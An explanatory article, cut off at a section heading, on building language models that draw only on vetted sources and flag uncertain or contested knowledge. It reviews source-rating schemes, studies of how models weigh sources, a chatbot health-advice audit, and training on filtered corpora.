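# Language models restricted to reputable sources that say when knowledge is uncertain or contested

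## What would such a model be, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models, and many people now ask them questions they would once have asked a search engine, a librarian or a doctor. ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, reports that over 230 million people a week use it for health and wellness advice. The editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites this figure in arguing for more research and regulation.

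Critics complain that language models learn from enormous collections of text that mix medical journals with anonymous forum posts, and that their answers sound equally assured whether the matter is settled or nobody has a firm answer. The proposed model is meant to address both complaints by drawing only on vetted material and stating plainly when something is unknown, thinly supported or disputed among experts. Quite different systems fit that description, depending on the stage at which the material is vetted.

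### How a language model learns and looks things up

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers have the model predict what comes next throughout a very large collection of text. After each prediction, a training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the right continuation more probable. This teaches the model grammar, style and a great many facts, since it is hard to predict the word after "the capital of Peru is" without something that works like knowledge of Peru. But the procedure rewards the model for matching the text, so when a false claim is common in the collection, it rewards predicting that claim as much as predicting a true one.

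Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses far less material. Developers train the model on a chosen set of example answers, or reward the kind of answer they want. This shapes how the model answers, including whether it ever replies that it does not know.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. Usually, nobody can trace a sentence in an answer back to the page it was learned from. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, counts this opacity among the layered weaknesses behind "hallucinations", the plausible falsehoods that these systems produce without anyone intending to deceive.

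Retrieval adds a look-up step. When a question arrives, the system searches the web or a private library and gives the model passages from the documents it finds, along with the question. The model still writes its answer by predicting the next word, so an answer that appears to rest on the documents can also draw on what the model learned in training. Shao therefore credits retrieval with improving accuracy but does not expect it to end hallucination.

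### Where a designer can restrict the sources

A parent might ask a chatbot whether stem cell treatment helps children with cerebral palsy. A designer who wants to keep a private clinic's sales page from influencing the answer can intervene at three points.

The earliest place to apply the restriction is the training data. The designer could pretrain the model on a vetted corpus, a collection that includes a text only if a person, an institution or a stated rule has approved it or its publisher. The model is then never trained on the sales page. This restriction is also the hardest to revise, because removing a publisher from the list later does not remove what the model has already learned from it. Vetting only the fine-tuning examples leaves the much larger pretraining collection unchanged.

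The usual way to restrict what the model may fetch is an allowlist, a list of approved sites or publishers. A hard allowlist blocks everything else, while a soft one only tells the model to prefer what is listed. An operator can edit the list in minutes, but it affects only the documents the model retrieves. If the sales page and many like it were in the pretraining data, the model still retains whatever it learned from them.

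Even a well-run search can return documents of unequal quality, so the last place to intervene is the model's choice of which ones to rely on. Shao describes a case from February 2025 in which Google's AI Overview, the generated summary in its search results, cited an April Fool's satire about "microscopic bees powering computers" as fact. An allowlist of publishers might not have stopped this, because respectable publishers also run April Fool's pieces. The system lacked source discernment, the practice of giving more weight to claims from more reliable sources.

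A promise that a chatbot "uses only trusted sources" may cover just one of these places. Most often, it probably refers to the allowlist, while the model itself learned from the open web.

### Clean sources and candid answers are separate things

Suppose a language model can draw only on peer-reviewed journals, and its only source on a certain herbal sleep remedy is a trial with thirty participants. If the model answers "Yes, the remedy improves sleep," it overstates the evidence, even though the source is reputable.

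Some experimental evidence suggests that training on reputable text is not enough to make a model express uncertainty. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) examines small models that were pretrained but not later trained on human feedback. The researchers asked GPT-2, an early English model, and a family of Japanese models factual questions, some within the range of the training text and some outside it. They drew thirty answers to each question and counted phrases such as "not sure", "perhaps" and "unknown". A model whose words tracked its knowledge would have used more of these phrases on the unfamiliar questions. None of the models used significantly more, including one that the researchers had trained on Classical Chinese. The Japanese models were trained on Wikipedia, and phrases of doubt appeared in at most 0.7% of their answers, whether or not the topic was familiar.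 The frequency of such phrases followed the rhetorical habits of the training text. Encyclopaedias use a flat declarative voice, and the models trained on one used the same voice even for topics outside their training text.

The question sets were tiny (ten familiar and twenty unfamiliar questions in English, five of each in Japanese), and the models are very weak by present standards. The result also applies only to pretrained models that have not yet been taught to express doubt.

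Conversely, a model can admit uncertainty without being restricted to reputable sources. A model trained on everything, including forums, can still reply that it does not know what the harbour master of Whitby earned in 1911. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives this some support. It reports that models given extra training only on mathematical tasks became substantially better at recognising uncertainty across all settings of the paper's test, with no loss of accuracy. The improvement came from practice at recognising doubt, since mathematics problems are not a more reputable source on history or medicine.

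Anyone who tests such a system has to measure its use of reputable sources separately from its candor about uncertainty. The usual measure of candor is calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. Testers also need to track how often the system abstains, either by declining to answer or by saying it does not know, because a system that abstains on everything is never wrong. Accuracy therefore means little without coverage, the share of questions the system answered.

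### Four reasons not to give a flat answer

"I don't know" can cover at least four situations, and they call for different replies.

Model uncertainty arises when a model lacks information that others may have. For example, the model has no record of what the harbour master of Whitby earned in 1911, but an archivist with the right ledger might. The natural remedy is retrieval, and the fallback is to abstain if the search finds nothing.

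In *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, McNeil (2026) lists "Will magnesium help me sleep?" among the everyday questions that lack the decades of research behind vaccines or fluoride. McNeil founded Metafact, a venture concerned with evidence on health questions, so he has a stake in the complaint that AI overstates such evidence. If the research is as thin as he suggests, a better search engine will not help, because nobody knows the answer with confidence. This is evidence uncertainty, and a candid answer describes what studies exist and how much they show. Shao makes much the same distinction between topics that lack reliable human knowledge and topics where it exists but the model cannot reach it.

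A question is contested when informed experts give different answers to it. Whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs is contested, because economists have many studies on it and interpret them differently. A candid reply sets out the main positions and the reasons for each. By contrast, experts agree that vaccines do not cause autism, although people still argue about it in public. Presenting that question as open would be false balance, which means giving weak claims the same standing as strong ones. A model that attached "experts disagree" to every answer would not be candid, because it would be wrong about many settled questions.

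*Should the law allow doctors to help terminally ill patients die?* Facts such as how existing laws have worked are relevant, but two people who agree on all the facts can still give opposite answers. The dispute is about values, so a reply that more research is needed would misdescribe it.

Questions often mix disputes about facts with disputes about values. Whether a government should raise the minimum wage depends on how it would affect jobs, which is contested, and on how much one cares about who gains and who loses.

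Models are not good at telling reasons for doubt apart, at least for the related distinctions researchers have tested. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* covers 18 leading models and compares questions that leave out information needed for a single answer with questions that have a single answer beyond the model's abilities. Even the strongest models struggled to tell the two apart, and the models that were better at this were not consistently more accurate. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models tended to call a question ambiguous and seldom said that they lacked the ability to answer it. This error leads users to reword questions that were already clear.

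Even documents from reputable sources may not support an answer. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models decline to answer when the material they are given is inadequate. Its examples include documents that give a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million, documents that omit the name of the chief executive the user asks about, and a request for a city's average income when the text contains only two individual salaries. Vetting publishers does not remove these problems, and it may add gaps by excluding relevant material. If a model searches a small approved library and finds no study of a treatment, it can truthfully report that the library contains none, but it cannot conclude that no evidence exists, because there may be studies outside the library.

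### What an audit of five chatbots found

One measure of the problem comes from an audit by Tiller and colleagues (2026), published in the medical journal *BMJ Open* in April 2026. In February 2025, they tested Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok, asking each chatbot ten questions in each of five fields (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance), for a total of 250 answers. They chose fields prone to misinformation and wrote the questions to push the models towards false claims or harmful advice. Two experts in each field rated the answers against criteria fixed beforehand, and also looked for false balance. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the publisher's summary, defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a lay person to ineffective treatment or harm if they followed it without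 professional guidance.

They judged 49.6% of the answers problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly so. Answers about vaccines and cancer were the best, and those about nutrition were the worst. The chatbots did not differ significantly in overall quality, although Grok gave more highly problematic answers than expected by chance. Closed questions, which often had one correct answer in line with the scientific consensus, got better answers than open ones. By BMJ Group's count, open questions produced 40 highly problematic answers, out of what must have been 49.

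The results show both of the problems described at the start of this section. Tiller and colleagues found that the chatbots answered with consistent confidence and refused only two of the 250 questions. Both refusals came from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. Many of the questions had good answers, so a system that answered well would have little need to refuse, but two refusals is very few when about 124 answers were problematic. The median reference list scored 40% for completeness, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate one. The researchers also point out that the models' data include question-and-answer forums and social media, while the scientific part is mostly limited to freely available articles, which make up 30–50% of published studies.

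The 49.6% figure comes from early-2025 models answering deliberately adversarial questions, so it is not an error rate for today's chatbots. Commercial systems have changed a great deal since then, and the researchers accept that the adversarial questions may have overstated how common problematic answers are. The audit also did not compare open systems with restricted ones, so it does not show how many of the bad answers a vetted library would have prevented.

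Newer results do not supply the missing rate either. Siebielec and Raciborski (2026), in *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, put 90 multiple-choice questions to four chatbots in March 2026, and the share of correct answers ranged from 86% for ChatGPT to 98% for Gemini. These figures are not comparable with the earlier audit's, because vaccines were among the audit's strongest fields and closed questions were the easier format. On stem cells, one of the audit's weaker fields, researchers at Simon Fraser University asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, all conditions with links to stem cell treatment. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers, according to the university's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots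 and 'concerning' health advice* (2026).

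## Who can judge which sources are reputable, people or the model itself?

Someone has to decide to exclude the private clinic's sales page from the library and include the children's hospital's page. The web is too large for editors to judge every page. Designers can use ratings that people have given to whole publishers, or they can let the model judge, since its training text already contains a good deal about most well-known publishers.

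### How people rate sources

The best-developed source ratings cover news. NewsGuard, a company that rates the journalistic quality of news websites, scores each site on nine criteria, including whether it publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. A site that scores below 60 out of 100 counts as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a similar website, grades factual reporting on a ten-point scale where higher scores are worse, and 7 or more means "low" or "very low". *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* used both lists so that its results would not depend on one organisation's definition of unreliable.

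Scientific publishing has an older filter called peer review, in which a journal asks a few other researchers to look for faults in a paper before publishing it. If serious faults come to light later, the journal can retract (formally withdraw) the paper. Public databases collect these retractions, so an operator can remove withdrawn papers from a library automatically. But retraction can be slow. In 1998, *The Lancet* published Andrew Wakefield's paper suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and it did not fully retract the paper until 2010. Until then, a library of all peer-reviewed papers would have included it. Medicine also grades the strength of evidence, separately from peer review.

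Expert raters agree fairly strongly about which news outlets are better than others, given that they use different criteria. If they disagreed widely, the choice of list would matter more than anything else about a restricted system. In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of ratings covering 11,520 web domains in total, including sets from NewsGuard, MBFC, the rating company Ad Fontes Media and a panel of professional fact-checkers. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 0 means two sets are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.

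Lin and colleagues then merged the ratings into one score per domain. Most domains lacked a rating from most of the raters (the fact-checkers, for example, rated only 60 domains), so the researchers first estimated the missing ratings from the existing ones. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of several measurements that captures as much of their variation as possible. This combination, called PC1 (the first principal component), accounts for 68% of the variation. On its scale from 0 to 1, Reuters scores 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86, Fox News 0.53 and Natural News 0.00. Researchers now use PC1 to test language models, but many of its inputs are estimates.

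The raters disagree most about outlets in the middle of the ranking. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, gets 0.75 from MBFC, 0.60 from Ad Fontes Media and 0.03 from the fact-checkers. Even if raters agree on the ranking, someone must still choose a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.60 would exclude 80% of the sites that the fact-checkers rated but only 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes Media, partly because the fact-checkers rated mostly poor sites.

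One of the six sets, the Iffy index, lists only unreliable sites, so the researchers gave a 1 to every domain not on it. That included a site called whatdoesitmean, which the fact-checkers gave a 0. A designer who treated absence from a blocklist as approval would accept that site as a source.

### Objections to source ratings

A publisher's rating doesn't show whether a particular claim is true. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that almost no outlet publishes content of uniform quality. Poor sites often reprint accurate Associated Press reports, and good newspapers make mistakes. But they argue that fact-checkers can examine only a small fraction of what appears online each day, so rating whole domains is less precise but manageable. This is a good reason to use a rating as a starting weight, but a weaker reason to use a hard allowlist, which can fully include one source and fully exclude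 another because of a small difference in score.

Rating schemes also serve some readers much better than others. Most of the established raters are American, and English-language outlets dominate the research that uses their ratings. A regional newspaper in Bengali or Amharic may have no rating, and a hard allowlist excludes unrated papers along with disreputable ones. Local raters could fill the gap. Until they do, a system can treat an unrated outlet as unknown rather than unreliable.

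Reputable bodies can also be wrong, and a list based on reputation will then spread their errors. On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. It held that the virus travelled mainly in droplets that soon fall to the ground. That July, in a commentary in the journal *Clinical Infectious Diseases* supported by more than 200 other scientists, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton argued that people could also catch the virus from much smaller particles that hang in indoor air, so ventilation mattered. By the end of April 2021, the WHO's public guidance acknowledged that the virus could spread this way in crowded or poorly ventilated rooms. Part of the dispute was about the word "airborne", which the WHO had reserved for diseases such as measles, but advice about ventilation depended on whether the virus could spread through these smaller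 particles.

In the summer of 2020, a chatbot restricted to the WHO's pages would probably have told users that the virus was not airborne, and it would have cited a reputable source. If its list had also included medical journals, it could have found the commentary disputing this and reported that experts disagreed. The open web contained the commentary too, along with many false claims about the virus, so the case is stronger evidence against narrow lists than against lists in general. Even a broad list would have helped only if the model reported the disagreement instead of picking the most official source.

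Whoever keeps the list also has editorial power, because excluding an outlet keeps its reporting from every user of the system. Combining several raters reduces this power somewhat. Lin and colleagues point out that each rater's biases then count for less, although a bias that all the raters share will remain. Another safeguard is to publish the list and its criteria and let outlets appeal, but commercial terms can restrict what is published. NewsGuard let Lin and colleagues print only five of its ratings as examples and barred them from publishing combined scores that included its ratings. The public PC1 score therefore leaves NewsGuard out, though including it changes the results very little.

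### Can a model recognise a reliable outlet?

A model could rate sites in seconds, including ones that no human rater has reached. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, tested how well six models rate news outlets. They gave each model the text of the outlets' home pages, asked it to label the outlets reliable or unreliable, and compared the labels for 2,286 outlets with NewsGuard's.

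The models labelled 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable the same way, depending on the model. They did worse on reliable outlets. GPT-4o mini labelled 32% of these unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. An allowlist drawn up by either of these two models would exclude many good outlets and admit few bad ones. Both models again had difficulty with outlets in the middle, labelling as unreliable about three quarters of those that MBFC rates as having medium credibility.

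The errors also had a political pattern. Loru and colleagues repeatedly drew equal samples of outlets from each combination of political leaning and reliability. Among outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models wrongly labelled right-leaning ones unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. The researchers think this is probably because extremist rhetoric and misinformation often appear together in the training text, which leads the models to mislabel legitimate right-leaning journalism with similar vocabulary. NewsGuard's ratings are themselves judgments, so a model that disagrees with them is not always wrong. But if a model chooses the list, its training data shapes the editorial decisions, and an outlet has nobody to appeal to.

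The models did almost as well without seeing the home pages. When the researchers gave them only the web address, Gemini's F1 score, which penalizes both wrongly flagged and missed sites, fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. This suggests that the models mostly recalled a site's reputation from training instead of inspecting the page. That is reasonable for a famous newspaper but much less useful for an obscure site that human raters have not reached, where a model's opinion would help most.

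An outlet's name alone can change whether a model judges a source credible. *Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) showed screenshots of news articles to models that can read images and asked whether each came from a credible source. In the model studied most closely, changing only the masthead from the *New York Times* to the *National Enquirer* moved the balance between "Yes" and "No" from about 99.8% "Yes" to about 1%. The model's ranking of eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with MBFC's, though with so few outlets the true figure could be far lower. The model overrated the *Daily Mail*.

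When an article carried a respected publication's name, the answer also stayed "Yes" even if the article was full of warning signs. Liao and Cao treat this as a failure to consider the evidence. But they asked about the source, so an answer based on that name is partly what they asked for.

### Does the model use what it knows about sources?

A model's knowledge that an outlet is unreliable helps only if it changes the model's answer. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether it does with an experiment called Learn2Discern. They first ask a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973, and record its reply as the prior. They then tell the model that a named news site gave a different number and ask, "What do you think now?" The new reply is the posterior,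 and its distance from the prior shows how far the claim moved the model.

The researchers made the claims by multiplying the true answer by one third, one half, one, two or three, so some claims were correct. They attributed the claims to 132 news sites, chosen so that popularity and reliability varied separately. A PC1 score of 0.7 divided high from low reliability. Reliable and unreliable sites were equally likely to be credited with a false number, so the researchers could separate the source's influence from the claim's. The questions came from trivia collections, opinion surveys, World Bank statistics and real search queries. The researchers tested thirteen models in about 670,000 trials.

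The main measure is source discernment, the correlation between how far the model moved and how reliable the source was:

source discernment = ρ(|P₁ − P₂|, S)

Here P₁ is the prior, P₂ the posterior, S the source's PC1 score and ρ Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation would be 1 if the model always moved further for the more reliable source and 0 if reliability made no difference.

Truth discernment works similarly, but replaces the source's reliability with the improvement that the claim offers:

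I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|

T is the true answer and C is the claim. Suppose a model first answers that Africa has 50 countries, when the true number is 54. A claim of 53 is closer to the truth than the model's answer, so the improvement is 4 − 1 = 3. A claim of 40 is further away, so the improvement is 4 − 14 = −10. A model with good truth discernment changes its answer more in response to the first claim than the second. The researchers also measured correct defence, the share of cases in which a model that started with the right answer kept it after seeing a wrong claim.

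Source discernment was close to zero for all thirteen models, between 0.019 and 0.06. Popularity influenced the models slightly more than reliability did, with overall correlations of 0.07 and 0.03. Ashkinaze and colleagues correctly describe this as roughly twice the reliance on popularity, but both correlations are very small. Truth discernment varied more, from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. Correct defence ranged from 53% to 92%, with GPT-5 again the best. Across all trials, models that started wrong moved away from the truth slightly more often (22.1% of trials) than towards it (21.3%). In a further 8.2% of trials, the model gave up a correct answer.

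The near-zero correlation probably makes the models look a little worse than they are, because measuring each move in the units of its question adds noise. A modest revision to a World Bank statistic can be a much bigger number than a large revision to a count of birds' legs. The researchers avoided this problem by also comparing pairs of sources on the same question with the same distortion. The models moved further for the more reliable source 51% or 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. But ties count as half, and the models did not move at all in nearly half of the trials, which also pulls this figure towards 50%. Even allowing for both effects, there is little sign that reliability mattered much.

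### Why good ratings have so little effect

A model might ignore reliability because it misjudges the sources, or because it judges them reasonably well but does not apply that judgment. To separate these explanations, Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted the model to rate the source from 0 to 1 before answering, and to change its answer more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones.

The models had a fair idea of which outlets were reliable, since their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with PC1. But the distance they moved had a correlation of only 0.46 with their own ratings, far from the 1 that consistent use would produce. Measured against the actual PC1 scores, source discernment under this prompt was only 0.089, so the models' knowledge of the outlets had very little effect on the final answer. Some of that knowledge was lost in rating the sources, and more was lost in applying the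 ratings, even right after the models wrote them down.

Asking the model to check whether its first answer was right improved correct defence, and asking it to reason step by step improved two of the measures of truth. Describing the task as Bayesian updating (weighing new evidence against an earlier belief) improved source discernment, but it also made the models change their answers too readily and abandon correct ones. The researchers recommend adding such instructions to systems that search the web because they require almost no extra resources, but a rise to 0.089 is too small to replace screening the sources beforehand.

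The set-up resembles hearsay, because a user claims that a newspaper said something, and a sensible reader might discount that whatever the newspaper's reputation. Ashkinaze and colleagues raised this objection themselves and retested two of the models. In one version, the prompt told the model that it had searched the web and verified that the source gave this answer. In the other, the claim appeared as a search result. Neither version changed source discernment significantly, so hearsay is an unlikely explanation, at least for those two models. However, a one-line search result is still much simpler than a full article with its own evidence.

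The age of the models also matters, since the newest, GPT-5, came out in August 2025 and several others are much older. Larger and newer models generally had better truth discernment and correct defence, so later models may well do better on both. Source discernment did not improve in the same way, and fell from 0.06 for GPT-4o to 0.032 for GPT-5. The researchers suggest that better reasoning helps a model notice an implausible claim, while judging a source takes specific knowledge that training may not supply. The basic test also asked only for a number, which left a model little room to weigh the source in its reply.

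The models handled outside claims best on the sets of questions they already answered well. They were also 93% more accurate about countries in the OECD, which are mostly rich, than about other countries. If that pattern holds in real search systems, models will make the worst use of retrieved information on the questions where they most need it.

Users seem to want models to weigh sources. Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 American chatbot users, matched to the national population by age and sex. Participants' average agreement with the principle that chatbots should give more weight to reliable sources was 8.09 on a nine-point scale. More than 80% said they would trust a chatbot less if it did not follow the principle, and a similar share said they would use it less. The high agreement is no surprise, since hardly anyone would argue for trusting unreliable sources equally. The answers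 about trust and use are also weak evidence of how people would actually behave.

### What happens when a bad source is already in front of the model

Ordinary retrieval gives a model whole documents rather than single numbers. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) studied this situation using invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so that no model could know the answers from training. They had GPT-4o write documents about these subjects in the style of trustworthy sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the *New York Times*, and of others, including Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site and unattributed conspiratorial writing. Each document had a web address, and the prompt told the model to discard untrustworthy sources.

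In the first task, the model gets a factual question whose answer appears only in a dubious document among irrelevant ones, and should reply "I don't know". In the second, a good and a bad source give slightly different answers, and the model should follow the good one. In the third, the model writes a factual summary based on a good and a bad source, and fails if it includes any fact from the bad one. The table shows the lowest and highest error rates across the combinations of sources.

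| Model | Only a dubious source | Conflicting sources | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3–99.8% | 10.2–33.8% | 19.7–79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3–71.3% | 2.7–29.3% | 4.7–67.3% |
| o4-mini | 95.8–99.7% | 1.3–7.2% | 23.7–78.8% |
| o3 | 99.2–100% | 1.3–27.7% | 40.7–86.7% |

Results on the first two tasks differed sharply. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, usually chose the better source when it had a choice. When it had only fan fiction, it repeated the fan fiction almost every time, despite the instruction to abstain. The models could evidently tell better sources from worse ones, but they rarely rejected the only available answer as not good enough. Summaries were worst when the bad source was Reddit. For every model in the table, more than half of those summaries included facts from Reddit.

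Ahdritz and Kleiman describe one summary in which Gemini 2.5 Pro identified fan fiction as a non-factual source in its reasoning but still included the story's "Climate Resilience Grant Program" in the finished text. Learn2Discern found much the same gap between rating a source and acting on the rating. This gap gives designers a practical reason to remove bad pages before the model reads them. Only listing trusted sites in the prompt has a weak effect. The researchers trace the problem partly to pretraining, in which documents usually don't indicate where they came from, and suggest adding source labels at that stage.

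However, the second task penalised cautious models by counting both "I don't know" and giving both answers as errors. The researchers also tested 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, after inserting conflicting details such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error rate of 24% on the pairs it saw, but it replied "I don't know" to 22% of them, so nearly all of its errors were abstentions. In one explanation, it called Reuters the more trustworthy source but still declined to choose. The most useful reply might have been to give both colours and say which came from Reuters, but that would also have counted as an error.

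### Which kinds of source win, and why repetition matters

Source labels do clearly affect models' answers in some circumstances. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or organisation, and made each model choose one answer. They first measured the probability the model gave each answer with no sources attached, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the probability changed.

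Government agencies influenced the models most, followed by newspapers, then named individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers, consistent with the effect of popularity in Learn2Discern.

The source labels mattered more here than in Learn2Discern, possibly because the studies were designed differently. Schuster and colleagues used invented facts and equally plausible answers, so the models had little except the source to go on. They also compared broad kinds of source, while Learn2Discern compared one news site with another. Both results would make sense if models respond to obvious differences, such as between a ministry and a stranger, but hardly at all to differences in quality between newspapers. A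 library restricted to reputable sources depends heavily on such differences in quality.

Even the preference for government sources was easy to overturn. When the researchers showed the same social media user's table twice, all the models switched from the government's answer to the user's, although the second copy added no evidence. Attributing a single copy to two different users had much less effect, so the switch came from the repeated text rather than the number of users. Sites on the open web copy one another freely, so a false claim could gain weight by appearing in several search results. A vetted library reduces this risk only if its publishers do not all repeat the same press release.

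Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. The researchers had more success fine-tuning a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources.

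The sources a model says it considers credible don't reliably predict the ones it chooses. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models' stated preferences were stronger than their actual choices but pointed the same way. In 38, a significant preference reversed. Designers also should not necessarily preserve the order from government down to individuals. Schuster and colleagues point out that lobbyists can capture institutions and that people at the margins of society are sometimes more credible than the official account. A model that always sided with the government agency would have done badly in 2020 on the question of whether COVID-19 was airborne.

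### Can a model use a track record that it can see?

Somewhat newer models do better when the prompt contains the evidence of reliability, so they don't need to remember a source's reputation. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B. Each model saw a log of river forecasts made by two fictional villagers over twenty weeks. One villager had been right in 18 weeks and the other in 10. The models then rated how likely a new forecast was to be true on a scale from 0 to 100, and their ratings were 15 to 41 points higher if the better forecaster endorsed it.

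Guan then asked about other claims. For five of the six models, the forecaster's good record made a difference of 18 to 30 points on claims about hidden natural causes, such as conditions in the goat pens causing a fever. For spiritual causes, such as spirits of the burial ground, the difference was never more than 6 points. It makes sense that skill at forecasting rivers should count for little on claims about spirits, but it is not obvious why it should count for so much on claims about fevers. The sixth model, Llama-3.3-70B, added only about 3 points for natural causes, which may be the more careful response. Giving each publisher a single score raises the same question. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that Drugs.com deserves more trust about drugs than about films, and that no large collection of ratings by source and topic exists.

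Another of Guan's experiments suggests that models can respond to the wrong features of a source. The experiment attributed meaningless statements in New Age language to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People in an earlier survey across 24 countries found the scientist more credible, but the models rated the spiritual leader higher in ten of twelve comparisons. When equally meaningless statements used the vocabulary of physics, the models rated the scientist higher in ten of twelve comparisons. The test was small, with only two statements of each kind, but the models seem to have given higher ratings when the speaker's role matched the vocabulary.

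These results suggest that a model might weigh news sources better if the system supplied each outlet's rating with the article instead of relying on the model to recall it. Neither Learn2Discern nor the SMeL Test tried this, and neither tested the strongest models of autumn 2026.

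## What happens when a model is trained only on vetted text?

Language models make little use of what they know about a source's reliability, and they often repeat a bad source when they have no better one. Developers can avoid relying on the model's judgement by leaving bad sources out of the training data. However, strict vetting also excludes most of the text they normally use, and a model can still make false statements when all its training data is true.

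### How developers restrict the training data

The simplest method is to approve certain publishers or collections and train on nothing else. Meta's science model Galactica came close to this in 2022. Its training corpus contained about 48 million papers, along with textbooks, encyclopaedias and databases of chemical compounds and proteins (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022, *Galactica*). Ordinary web pages, which the researchers also filtered, made up only about 1%.

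Approving publishers one by one is slow, so developers more often sort web pages with a learned quality filter. A large language model labels a sample of text as good or bad, a small classifier learns to reproduce the labels, and the developer runs the classifier over the full collection. Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) did this in *FinerWeb-10BT* with part of FineWeb, a public collection of English web text containing 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). GPT-4o mini labelled 328,472 lines from 20,000 documents, and the classifier then labelled a sample of ten billion tokens. Small models trained on the cleaned sample scored higher on a test of everyday reasoning and reached their targets with up to 25% less data.

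None of the labels concerned whether the text was true. Henriksson and colleagues note that there is no universal standard for "high-quality" data, and they define it as continuous English written by people and taken from the main part of a page, such as a forum post or blog. The low-quality categories include spam, menus, legal notices and offensive content. This filter could keep a fluent blog post claiming that vaccines cause autism. It would probably remove a list of references, which a reader would need to check a claim, because bibliographic lines are a low-quality category.

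Other filters select pages for their educational value. To make FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, the developers had the model Llama 3 score pages from 0 to 5 on how useful they would be for teaching, and kept those that scored at least 3. This score mostly rewards clear explanation. A well-organised lesson on how homeopathy works could score well, while a journal's two-line retraction notice could score badly despite being true and important. The filter doesn't check accuracy, though teaching material is probably more accurate than the average web page.

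Developers can also have a language model rewrite approved texts as lessons, questions and worked answers. The French company Pleias did this for SYNTH, a training collection it released in November 2025, starting from about 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors list as "vital". Rewriting produces much more training text from a small set of sources and presents each fact in several ways. But it can also introduce errors. If the rewriting model gets a date wrong, the faulty lesson still counts as derived from an approved article.

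### How much vetted text there is

Many leading developers no longer publish the size of their training runs, but some do. Alibaba reported training Qwen3, a family of models it released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens.

| Collection or training run | Tokens | What the text is |
|---|---|---|
| Galactica's corpus (2022) | 106 billion | Mostly scientific papers and reference works |
| SYNTH models' training (2025) | Under 200 billion | Exercises written by models from chosen Wikipedia articles |
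| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | 1.3 trillion | Web pages that a classifier scored as educational |
| FineWeb (2024) | 15 trillion | Web pages after cleaning by simple rules |
| Qwen3's training (2025) | About 36 trillion | A general mixture in 119 languages |

Qwen3 was trained on about 340 times as many tokens as Galactica's corpus contained. FineWeb-Edu is closer in size to Qwen3's training data, but only because nobody vetted its publishers.

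A developer can train on the same library more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as useful as the same amount of new text, and that further passes added less and less. Galactica's developers made a little over four passes, for a total of 450 billion tokens, which is still about one eightieth of Qwen3's total.

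Training only on vetted text limits a model's knowledge more than its grammar. *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) trained models with fewer than ten million parameters (weights) on simple synthetic children's stories, and the models wrote fluent English. A small corpus can therefore be enough for a model to learn to write correct sentences, at least on simple subjects. But the model can't learn facts that the corpus leaves out, and scientific papers contain little about bus passes, football or how people write to their landlords.

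Even facts in the library may be hard for the model to use if each appears only once. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, trained models on biographies of invented people and then asked them questions about those people. When each biography appeared in a single wording, the models could reproduce the text but answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. When each appeared in several wordings, with the sentences in different orders, accuracy rose above 90%. The open web has this variety because many sites describe the same thing. A small vetted library has much less, which is the best argument for rewriting approved texts.

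### Galactica, phi and SYNTH

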